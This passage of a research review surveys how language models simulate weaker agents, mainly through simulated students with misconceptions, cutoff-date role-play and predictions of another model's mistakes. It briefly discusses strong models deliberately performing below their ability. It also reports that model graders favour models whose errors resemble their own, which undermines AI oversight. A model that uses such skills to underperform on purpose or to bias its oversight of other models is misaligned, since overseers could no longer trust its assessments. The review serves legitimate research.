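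Removing names from the training text produces a different kind of ignorance. For *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184 before training. They trained each model twice, on the original text and on the text without names. The table shows the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters on two standard sets of factual questions:

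| Percentage correct | Trained with names | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no source text given | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD, no source text given | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA, source text given | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| SQuAD, source text given | 55.9 | 59.8 |

The models trained without names recalled almost nothing but were better at using a supplied text. Recall fell partly because software also replaces the names in each question, and no model could answer a question such as where PERSON184 was born. The approach suits tasks where a model should rely on supplied evidence. It can't produce a model with knowledge only up to 2021, because it removes named facts from every period.

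### Do models know their own cutoff?

To answer as if it were 2021, a model has to know which of its facts are from later. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) argues that models cannot judge this reliably, so prompting them to ignore everything after a cutoff date fails. The paper instead uses software to check the date of each claim.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models for their cutoff and compared the answer with the developer's date and with a measurement. For the measurement, they put 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to each model and looked for dates after which the quality of its answers fell sharply:

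| | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Measured falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | October 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

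Models that were wrong about their cutoff usually put it too early. gpt-oss-120b's answer was about two years before the measured drop and matched GPT-3.5's published cutoff. The model may have picked up the date from text about older chatbots. This is only a guess, but it fits how models learn, because a model's training text can't describe the finished model.

A correct answer about its training cutoff is not good evidence that a model has self-knowledge, because a developer can teach it the official date. Llama-3.3-70B gives its developer's date, although its knowledge of the news fell off earlier. On Qian and colleagues' financial facts, its accuracy dropped to chance for facts after the middle of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts dated up to early 2023. The two measurements of its knowledge differ by more than two years, so a single cutoff date is a simplification. Events from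 the last months of a model's training data are also likely to be poorly covered, because people keep writing about an event for years.

A model's stated cutoff can also be too early. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past that date. They recommend using the release date as a safe upper limit, as long as nobody has since added newer information to the model's standing instructions.

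A model can judge when its knowledge ends without being able to judge which individual facts it knows. GPT-5 claimed to know financial facts only up to the third quarter of 2024, which is exactly when its accuracy fell and matches its official cutoff. Within the period it knew, it was poor at judging which facts it knew. Across the whole set, it claimed to know 38% of the facts and was right about 95% of those, but it also picked the correct answer from four options for 61% of the facts it said it did not know. The gap between claimed knowledge and accuracy was widest for share prices, where it claimed to know 5% and got 59% right. When GPT-5 said it did not know a figure, it may have been honestly reporting that it could not recall it, even if it could recognise it among the options.

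Poor knowledge of dates can't fully explain why prompted cutoffs fail. Asai and colleagues' 900 events were all ones that Llama-3.3-70B had dated correctly when asked directly. With the plain instruction, the model still said that the event had occurred, or otherwise failed, in 28% of cases. It could recall the date but did not apply it, much as models in the false-belief tests could state what a character knew and then predict behaviour as if the character knew more. Restating the cutoff and the relevant dates before answering removed more than half of those failures.

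## Performing at a lower level of ability

A person who lacks a skill makes different errors from a person who lacks a fact. Someone who has not heard an election result can only leave it out or guess, but a child who has not learned to borrow in subtraction often uses another method that gives a specific wrong answer. A model playing this child has to follow the child's method, so removing information from its prompt is not enough.

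### A wrong method and its answers

Raphael, the simulated third-grader in the subtraction lesson of Xu and colleagues, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, whichever number it belongs to. For 325 − 74, he works out 5 − 4 = 1 in the ones column and 7 − 2 = 5 in the tens column, brings down the 3 and gets 351. He also knows the subtraction facts up to 20 by heart. These two features of his profile determine his answers:

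| Problem | Correct answer | Raphael's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 |
| 325 − 74 | 251 | 351 |
| 325 − 30 | 295 | 315 |
| 120 − 70 | 50 | 150 |

Raphael gets 58 − 23 right because no column needs borrowing, and 18 − 9 because he remembers the answer. An imitator could match his score of two out of five by making three mistakes at random, but a faithful imitator would miss the other three problems and give the same wrong answers he does. A profile containing only the fact that Raphael had not learned to borrow would not be enough to determine those three answers.

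### Rating the difficulty of four exams

Most tests of simulated students give the model much less than this. In the broadest, Li and colleagues told 21 models only that the student was weak, average or good. They used the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT. All four exams have difficulty levels measured on real test-takers, with more than 300 students per question for the medical exam.

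The table shows the rank correlation between the real difficulty and the ratings that the models gave as observers, with the answers in view, when the prompt named no level of student:

| | Medical | Cambridge | SAT reading | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
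| Llama-2-7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Old and small models such as Llama-2-7B lower the average, which is 0.28. But more capable models did not reliably score higher, since GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1 on every exam except the medical one. The models' ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

Li and colleagues asked models to rate the questions in the role of a weak, average or good student. The same role improved some models' ratings and made others' worse. But when the researchers averaged each model's ratings across the roles, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

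Averaging can do this even if no single simulation is faithful. Each rating combines some information about the real difficulty with some error, and errors that differ between ratings partly cancel out. If k ratings each have a correlation of r with the real difficulty and of c with one another, the correlation of their average is

r · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

For four ratings with r = 0.34 and c = 0.36, the formula gives 0.47, the same as GPT-5's result. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide to rank correlations. Li and colleagues also attribute the gain to averaging out noise. Another possible reason is that real test-takers have a mix of ability levels, so an average over levels is closer to what the exam measures. Averaging four ratings from the same prompt would help separate these explanations.

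### Taking the exams as a weak student

GPT-5's near-perfect SAT reading score as a weak student was typical of how the models played the role. Playing a weak student changed accuracy by one percentage point or less in about 70% of the 84 combinations of model and exam. In 35 of the 84, the model did slightly better as a weak student than with no role. Some changes were larger, such as a 5.5-point fall for Llama-2-13B on the medical exam and a 2.7-point rise for GPT-4.1 on SAT reading.

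Li and colleagues also treated the 21 models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them. The correlation between these estimates and the questions' difficulty for people was 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT maths. Of the questions that people found hardest on the medical exam, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models, compared with 22% to 32% on the other exams.

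### Is this a curse of knowledge?

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to a curse of knowledge. The stronger models tend to underestimate how hard questions are, which fits this explanation, as does GPT-5's result compared with GPT-4.1's. The models are in much the same position as Tullis and Feder's students after the students had learned the answers.

But Llama-2-7B answered only 23% of the SAT maths questions correctly, and its difficulty ratings had almost no relation to the real difficulty. If knowing the answers were the main problem, models that know less should judge difficulty better. Some ability therefore seems necessary to judge difficulty. The experiment also has no group of observers who rated the questions without seeing the answers, a comparison Fischhoff needed to show that knowing an outcome changed people's judgments.

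Li and colleagues also report that the models' difficulty ratings barely predicted their own mistakes, with an average AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5 did best at 0.67. They interpret this as a lack of self-knowledge, but the models had rated the difficulty of the questions, not their own chance of getting them wrong. On the medical exam, most questions that were hard for people were easy for models, so even perfect ratings of difficulty for people would have predicted the models' mistakes poorly.

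The evidence from acting is weak for a different reason. The medical exam prompt described the student in one sentence: "You are a weak student with low-level medical proficiency." It also included an instruction to work out the answer step by step, which is how one would request a correct answer too. It included no statement that the student makes mistakes and no description of them.

Balog and Bakken's prompt allowed mistakes, but Gemini-3.7-Flash still scored 98.5%. In another prompt, they told two models to act as a below-average pupil, and one largely ignored the instruction. Neither prompt described the errors that children make, so it is unclear whether the models were unable to imitate weak students or had too little instruction.

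Removing information worked better for less capable models. When the models could use only four facts from each text, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within 3.1 points of the pupils' average, and GPT-5.4 came within 12.9. A stronger model may be better at working out the answer from the remaining facts. It made little difference whether the model chose the four facts or Balog and Bakken picked them at random, so the improvement came mainly from the amount of information removed.

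### Describing what the student can do

More detailed descriptions give much better results. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models played students at the four standardised achievement levels of a US national maths test. When the levels were mixed in their real proportions, the simulations recovered the order of question difficulty with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

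Zhou and colleagues themselves used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. The problems draw on five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A student either has or lacks each skill, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. Zhou and colleagues turned each profile into sentences about what the student could and could not do, and had models answer the test under three conditions:

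- with no profile, predicting the answers of a typical student
- with random profiles, in which each skill was present half the time
- with profiles as common as they were among the real students

Each condition had 536 simulated students. The table shows the rank correlation between the difficulty of the problems for simulated and real students:

| | No profile | Random profiles | Realistic mix of profiles |
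|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (reasoning) | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (no reasoning) | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B (no reasoning) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The profiles improved the item profile considerably for most of these models and brought the spread of scores closer to that of the real students. Without profiles, 64.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated students got every problem right, and the group produced only five patterns of right and wrong answers. With random profiles, the group produced 133 patterns, compared with 267 for the real students.

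Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve the problems but still got many of them wrong when the student profile required it, which is good evidence against the claim that strong models can't set aside correct answers. Its average score for each profile was also close to the score expected of real students, with a typical error of about 1.5 points out of 15. Reasoning probably helped because a model has to identify the skills a problem requires before it can predict whether the student would fail.

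However, the profiles already specify what weak students find hard, so the model does not have to discover it. Once the model knows that a student cannot borrow, it only has to recognise the problems that need borrowing. The realistic mix of profiles also came from the answers of the same 536 students whose results the models were meant to reproduce. This is a smaller concern, because random profiles already gave most of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues scored each answer only as right or wrong, so their results do not show whether the models' wrong answers were ones a student would give.

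### Giving the right wrong answer

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, tested individual answers directly. They used 1,857 school maths questions whose wrong options experts had written to match particular misconceptions. For example, a student may believe that the range of a list is its largest number. For the list 2, 2, 4, 17, −10, this student would answer 17 instead of 27. The model received the misconception and had to choose the answer that followed from it:

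| Percentage correct | Solving the question | Choosing the student's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4 | 40.8 |

Every model was much worse at choosing the student's answer than at solving the question. But the models that were better at maths were generally also better at following a misconception. Part of the gap may come from vague descriptions of the misconceptions. Some descriptions fit several wrong answers, so even a perfect imitator would sometimes choose one the student didn't.

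*MalruleLib* (2026) reports the same kind of gap in nine models, across 101 documented wrong methods. The models did considerably worse when they had to apply a student's method to a type of problem different from the example. They did better when they could see the student's written working.

Ross and Andreas also trained Llama-3.1-8B without any real students' errors. The model invented a wrong answer, inferred a misconception that would explain it, and then answered the question again as a student with that misconception. Training gave more weight to examples where the second answer matched the first. This slightly raised the share of correctly chosen student answers, from 40.8% to 44.4%. They report how accurately the model solved the questions only before this training, so it is unclear whether the training reduced that accuracy.

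In a conversation, the model must also maintain the misconception while a teacher questions it. One simulated pupil with Raphael's profile correctly answered 295 when asked how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325. Another recognised its own mistake and explained it to the teacher. In the subtraction lesson, Xu and colleagues classified 66.9% of the recorded violations of the profile as knowledge the pupil should not have, and 12.4% as insight or learning the pupil should not show. These figures do not measure how often such errors occur, because the researchers selected conversations that contained at least one violation.

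When Xu and colleagues repeated the questions that had caused these errors, more capable models generally kept to the profile better. Extensive reasoning made GPT-5.5 slightly better at this when it received the question alone, but slightly worse when the earlier conversation was included.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested how simulated students respond to feedback. A real student should be more likely to drop a wrong answer when the teacher addresses the misconception behind it than when the feedback is irrelevant. The seven models dropped their wrong answers at high and nearly equal rates whatever the feedback. The prompt gave the student's wrong answer but not the misconception, so the models may not have known which feedback was relevant. Still, a model that only lacked that information could also have kept the wrong answer, and these models usually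 dropped it.

### Training on real students' answers

Fine-tuning on real answers can teach a model errors that nobody has described. Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, did this with two small Llama models. They used about 85,000 written answers to 49 reading questions by American sixth-graders, and about 11,000 answers to 50 programming problems by college students. The training had two stages:

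1. The model learned to write each student's real answer, given the question and a number for the student's ability.
2. The model learned to prefer answers whose scores suited that ability.

For the second stage, Scarlatos and colleagues used item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model. Suppose a weak student's answer to a question scored 0 and another student's answer scored 2. If item response theory gives students at the weak student's level a 70% chance of scoring 0 and a 5% chance of scoring 2, the researchers train the language model to prefer the first answer for that level.

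The simulated students then answered questions that were not in the training data, and a separate model marked them. The table shows the results for the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters:

| Correlation | Prompt only | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: requested ability and score | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Reading: predicted and real difficulty | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
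| Programming: requested ability and score | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Programming: predicted and real difficulty | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The full training made the scores match the requested ability much more closely. It also improved the item profile compared with prompting, but most of that gain came from the real answers in the first stage. On the reading questions, assuming that a new question was as hard as the most similar old one gave a correlation of 0.60, so simulating students had only a modest advantage. Small differences are uncertain because each set had only about 50 questions.

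The second stage did not consistently make the answers themselves more realistic. On reading questions, the simulated answers matched the distribution of real answers slightly less closely than they had after the first stage, and some just repeated the passage. Scarlatos and colleagues compared whole groups of answers, so they did not test whether the model could predict what an individual student would write.

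These small models also had trouble acting as strong students. On questions that asked for the main idea of a passage, the simulated students often just listed facts, even when the requested ability was high. The model therefore overestimated how hard these questions were, whereas a curse of knowledge would lead it to underestimate their difficulty. It is unclear whether the same training would work as well on a frontier model, which has much more knowledge to hold back.

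The chess simulators of Yang and colleagues are better evidence about individual answers, because each one learned from a single player's record and had to predict that player's other moves. Their separate test of how simulated students respond to teaching is less informative about realism, because it rewards a simulator for answering correctly after guidance, whether or not the real student would have. A simulator could therefore score well by giving up misconceptions too easily.

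### Does learning mistakes damage correct knowledge?

Training on students' errors can make a model less capable in general. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar and Liu (2024) trained models on conversations between students and tutors, and the models then did significantly worse on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and common sense.

Later work suggests that the damage depends on the mix of examples. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on algebra errors generated by software, after the models had learned to solve at least 90% of the equations correctly. One such error is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 2(3x + 4) becomes 6x + 4 instead of 6x + 8.

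When a model learned a single misconception, it also began to make mistakes on types of equation where the misconception did not apply. A real student with one misconception would still solve those correctly, so this overgeneralisation made the imitation worse as well as damaging the model's knowledge. Adding correct examples largely fixed both problems. For most misconceptions, one correct example for every four with the error was enough to restore much of the lost accuracy, and the model still made the intended mistake where it applied.

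Learning ten misconceptions at once did not cause the same damage, even without extra correct examples. With enough training data, the models learned to reproduce the errors on request, while their accuracy when asked to solve equations correctly rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that training on many kinds of error helps a model distinguish errors from correct reasoning.

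The training worked only when the examples included each step of the solution. With final answers alone, the models reproduced the intended error less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. For the equation 2(3x + 4) = 20, a student who makes the bracket error gets x = 8/3 instead of 2, but 8/3 alone does not show which step went wrong. School records usually contain only final answers. They may also contain too few, since the models reliably learned only one of the ten misconceptions from 80 worked examples of each.

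## Predicting and teaching a particular weaker model

A model that imitates one particular weaker model has much the same task as the chess simulators, which learned to predict a single player's moves. It has to reproduce mistakes that other models of the same strength do not make.

Which problems are hard depends a good deal on the model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a test with 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano had failed at least once. When gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, 32.3% of them moved between the groups "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Some of this movement reflects a difference in overall strength, and some is chance, since eight attempts give only a rough estimate. Difficulty isn't fixed even for a single model, which may fail a problem only because its answer reaches the length limit.

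One way to test whether a model is imitating a particular weaker model is to name a different one and see whether its answers change. Suppose two weak models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, with independent errors. On about 42 questions, one will be right and the other wrong. An imitator that reproduces only their accuracy gives the same answers for both, so on each of those 42 questions it matches only one of them. If agreement means being right or wrong on the same questions, its average agreement with the two can't exceed 79%. In a July 2026 experiment, stronger models could approach a weaker model's accuracy, but they rarely changed their answers when a different weaker model was named.

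An imitator that ignores the name of the model it is asked to imitate does better if the two weak models make similar mistakes. If they differ on only 20 questions, it can reach 90% agreement. A researcher therefore needs to know how much models' mistakes already overlap before treating high agreement as successful imitation.

### Why models share mistakes

Two models trained on much the same text can pick up the same misconceptions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that each model's wrong answers have distinctive patterns but also correlate enough across models to sort the models into groups. Because an imitator can match shared mistakes without any information about its target, only the mistakes particular to the target test whether the imitator models it accurately.

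Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues also analysed a leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more often. On the four-option leaderboard, a Llama model that handles images and a closely related text-only model chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Training data probably plays a role, but this is an inference because the analysis did not include it as a separate factor.

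Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure. The κ used by Geirhos and colleagues counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong options. Goel and colleagues' measure corrects for chance as κ does, but it compares the probabilities two models give to each option.

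Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with k options, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Suppose two fully confident models miss the same 50 of 100 four-option questions but always choose different wrong options. Their κ is 1, but on the new measure their observed agreement is 0.5 and their chance agreement is 0.33, which gives a similarity of 0.25.

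Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, which was steeper among models with assistant training.

This trend is of little help to a strong model imitating a much weaker one, because it concerns models of similar accuracy. If the strong model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the weak one 60, the strong model's own mistakes can match at most 5 of the weak model's 40 mistakes. It has to produce at least 35 others deliberately, which requires knowing something about the weak model.

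Overlapping mistakes also bias supervision. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

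Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model in each of 12 pairs on the weaker model's answers. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they accounted for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

### Learning from a record of past answers

A name alone gives a model little information about its target's individual mistakes, but a record of them can give much more. Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models*. A *correctness model* is any system that estimates the probability that an answer is right. The researchers built theirs by fine-tuning language models on about 10,000 of a target's past results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and tested them on about 3,500 other questions. Some predictors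 saw only the question, while others also saw the target's full answer. The table shows how well two models of similar size predicted whether Llama3-70B would be right:

| Predictor | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.75 | 80.7% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.75 | 84.4% | 0.88 |

With the answer hidden, Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting whether Llama would succeed. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always forecast success would score about 78% too. The AUROC of 0.75 is more informative, because it shows that both predictors had learned something about which questions Llama misses, and about equally much. When the two models predicted Qwen's success instead, Qwen's AUROC was slightly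 higher than Llama's (0.76 against 0.73), but Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across other models.

Seeing the answer helped Qwen more than Llama, most likely because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly. It scores 83.5% on MMLU, so it can often detect Llama's mistakes. The pattern is clearer among Gemma models of different sizes. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, judged its own answers correctly 68.7% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter version judged the smaller model's answers correctly 83.1% of the time.

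The stronger model's advantage here comes at least partly from grading the weaker model's answers, which it can do by comparing them with the right answers it knows. A model can be very good at this without being able to predict which wrong answer the weaker model would give.

The researchers then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. They compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record, keeping the total amount of training the same. The combined predictor was more accurate for all eight targets, averaging 82.9% against 80.7% for the separate ones. It also predicted Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, slightly better than a predictor trained on that record (80.0% against 78.7%). Much of what it learned must therefore apply to models in general, such as which subjects they tend to do worse on.

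The combined predictor also learned something about individual models. In a version that saw only the question and the target's chosen letter, removing the target's name from the training examples lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. The name helped because the predictor had seen that model's results and could connect them to the name. Even without names, the combined predictor did better than one trained only on the target (74.5%), so the shared patterns mattered more. The wording of an answer also helped, perhaps because models phrase things differently when they are unsure.

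A small model with a good record of a larger model's answers can predict which of them are right better than the larger model itself can. The combined predictor separated Llama3-70B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85. When the researchers asked Llama3-70B, without extra training, whether its own answers were right, its probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.58. Part of the difference comes from practice at the task, since the small model had seen thousands of marked examples.

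A record of a weaker model's past results can help another model predict it without any training. Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B how Gemma3-27B had done on the five most similar past questions, which raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy in predicting Gemma3-27B from 80.7% to 83.3%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit, so a model needs some ability to use the examples.

A predictor trained on one test transfers only partly to another. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the combined predictor ranked answers by their chance of being right as accurately as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did. But its probabilities were too far from the real success rates until the researchers adjusted them using 5% of the new data. In Tullis and Feder's terms, its resolution transferred better than its calibration.

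These predictors forecast only whether an answer is right. They can capture which items a weaker model gets right and wrong, but they don't show that a model could predict the specific wrong answers the weaker model gives.

### Deciding when to explain

A teacher can use predictions of a student's mistakes to decide when help is worthwhile. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested this with two models that are now very old, a larger Flan-T5 as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. The student answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require a chain of facts. The teacher could explain only a limited share of the questions, so it had to choose which ones.

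The teacher first saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. For each new question, it then answered as if it were the student, once with the student's own explanation and once with the teacher's. This gave two estimates of the student's confidence in the correct answer, and the value of explaining was the difference:

expected value = confidence with the teacher's explanation − confidence without it

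If the teacher expects its explanation to raise the student's confidence from 0.3 to 0.8, the explanation's value is 0.5. If it expects a rise from 0.9 to 0.95, the value is 0.05, and the teacher should spend its effort elsewhere.

Saha and colleagues compared this with a version in which the student reported its real confidence in both cases:

| | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No explanations from the teacher | 58% |
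| The teacher explains every question | 63% |
| The teacher chooses by simulating the student (best result) | 71% |
| The teacher chooses by the student's real confidence (best result) | 81% |

Simulating the student produced a little over half the gain that measuring it directly did. This is direct evidence that the teacher's model of the student was useful but incomplete. Explaining only well-chosen questions worked better than explaining all of them, because some explanations turned the student's right answers into wrong ones. Ranking questions by the teacher's own confidence did not work, because that confidence is a poor guide to which questions the student needs explained.

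The 71% depended on the teacher having the correct answers. When the teacher used its own answers and explained a fifth of the questions, choosing by simulation improved accuracy by at most 2 points. The version that uses the student's real confidence is more an upper limit than a practical method, because the student has to try every explanation before the teacher can choose among them.

Newer models need much less evidence to infer what a learner doesn't know, at least in a simple setting. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a learner moves down through a network of points and collects a reward at each. The learner knows only some of the connections between points. The teacher sees the whole network and one path the learner took, and can reveal a single connection.

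The ideal teacher works backwards from the path to what the learner probably knows. If the learner passed up a large reward nearby, it may not know the connection that leads there. For each connection x, the ideal teacher calculates

expected gain = Σ P(K | path) · [V(K + x) − V(K)]

Here K is a possible set of known connections, V(K) is the highest total reward the learner can reach using those connections, and the sum is over every possible K. A simpler teacher would reveal a connection between high rewards.

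The ideal teacher's calculation best fit most of the language models' choices, and the models relied on shortcuts less than people did. They therefore probably took the learner's knowledge into account, though a good fit does not show how they reached their choices.

Harootonian and colleagues also asked the models to start by picking three connections the learner probably did not know. The models picked sensible ones, but the exercise did not reliably improve their teaching, although it had helped people. In SimpleToM, by contrast, a reminder of what a character knew often improved the next answer. The exercise may have helped less because most models in the teaching game were already close to the ideal and had little room to improve.

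The learner in this game always chose the best path it knew. Its only weakness was missing facts, so its path was a reliable clue to its knowledge. A weaker language model can have all the facts and still reason incorrectly, which makes its wrong answers much harder to interpret.

### Setting problems at the edge of a learner's ability

In recent systems, one model sets problems for another to learn from. The learner attempts each problem several times, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) showed that, with most existing methods, a model learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves. Many of these methods score each attempt against the average for the same problem, and if all attempts have the same result, none differs from the average.

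If the learner solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a learner attempts a problem eight times, the chance that it succeeds at least once and fails at least once is 99% for a problem it solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 5% of the time and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. A teacher therefore has to find problems that this particular learner sometimes solves.

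Most of these systems measure difficulty from the learner's attempts instead of asking the teacher to estimate it. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), for example, the learner attempts each problem eight times. The system drops problems that the learner solves every time or never, and classes the rest as hard (one or two successes), medium (three to six) or easy (seven). Half of the training problems then come from the hard group.

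R-Zero, a system that *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on, does not even need to know the right answers. If m is the share of attempts that give the learner's most common answer, the problem-setter receives a reward of

1 − 2 · |m − ½|

A problem gets a reward of 1 if 5 of the learner's 10 attempts agree, and 0.2 if 9 agree. The reward is higher for problems the learner is unsure about, whether or not its most common answer is correct.

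Repeated attempts take a lot of compute, as *Tool-R0* (2026) notes, so other systems train a small model to predict the learner's success rate. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains this predictor alongside the learner so that its estimates keep up as the learner improves. The predictor in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) learned to rank problems by difficulty within a few training steps. Like the correctness models, both predictors learn from a record of the learner's results.

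In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a language model does act as the teacher, but it too checks the student's past results. It sets how much of a hint the student, a small model, gets with each maths problem. In one round, it checked the results of giving larger hints for problems the student always failed. Between 55% and 60% of those problems were no longer complete failures the next time, so it increased the hints again for similar problems. It slowly reduced the hints for problems the student solved more than half the time.

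Developers' preference for measurement is only weak evidence that a teacher's unaided estimates would be poor, because the learner has to attempt the problems during training anyway. The 10-point gap that Saha and colleagues found is better evidence. Direct estimates also fail for human students. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models' predictions of how many pupils would solve a maths problem had correlations near zero with the real figures.

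Even an accurate measure of difficulty does not show which problems are worth learning from. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* with two copies of a small Llama model, a teacher and a student. They chose maths problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher never saw these problems. It wrote easier ones, the student trained on them briefly, and the teacher was rewarded for the student's improvement on a sample of the hard problems.

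Students trained only on the hard problems solved 9.6% of a separate hard set at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's best problems raised this by 9.3 percentage points. The three teachers rewarded for problems of moderate difficulty helped less, and students learned little or nothing from the problems one of them produced. These three teachers' problems also covered a much narrower range of topics, but 55% came with a fully correct solution, compared with only 32.8% of the first teacher's best problems.

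The successful teacher was no stronger than its student at the start, and training it to teach did not make it better at solving the hard problems. It learned to teach from feedback on what helped, so its success is not evidence that a model can work out a learner's needs by reflection alone.

Training a student to test every set of problems takes a lot of computing. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the benefit with less computing, by checking whether learning from a new problem would change the student's weights in the same direction as learning from a set of target problems. In a test that began with coding problems, average accuracy with this method was 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on maths, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% when the problem-setter was rewarded for difficulty. The maths gain is uncertain because results varied by almost 3 points between training runs. Rewarding difficulty did no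 better on maths than giving the problem-setter no reward of its own (48.0%, in a single run).

Good estimates of difficulty do not always improve learning. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from training on logic problems in order of difficulty instead of in random order. Ordering problems by difficulty is different from using difficulty to choose which problems to include, so this finding doesn't conflict with the results on selection.

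*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutors trained to increase what a fixed student model can do on its own afterwards. It warns that such a tutor may overfit to that model's particular failures, and recommends training with a variety of students. Without that variety, a tutor could become very good at correcting one model's mistakes but remain poor at identifying what a different learner doesn't understand.

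## Whether a model has special access to itself

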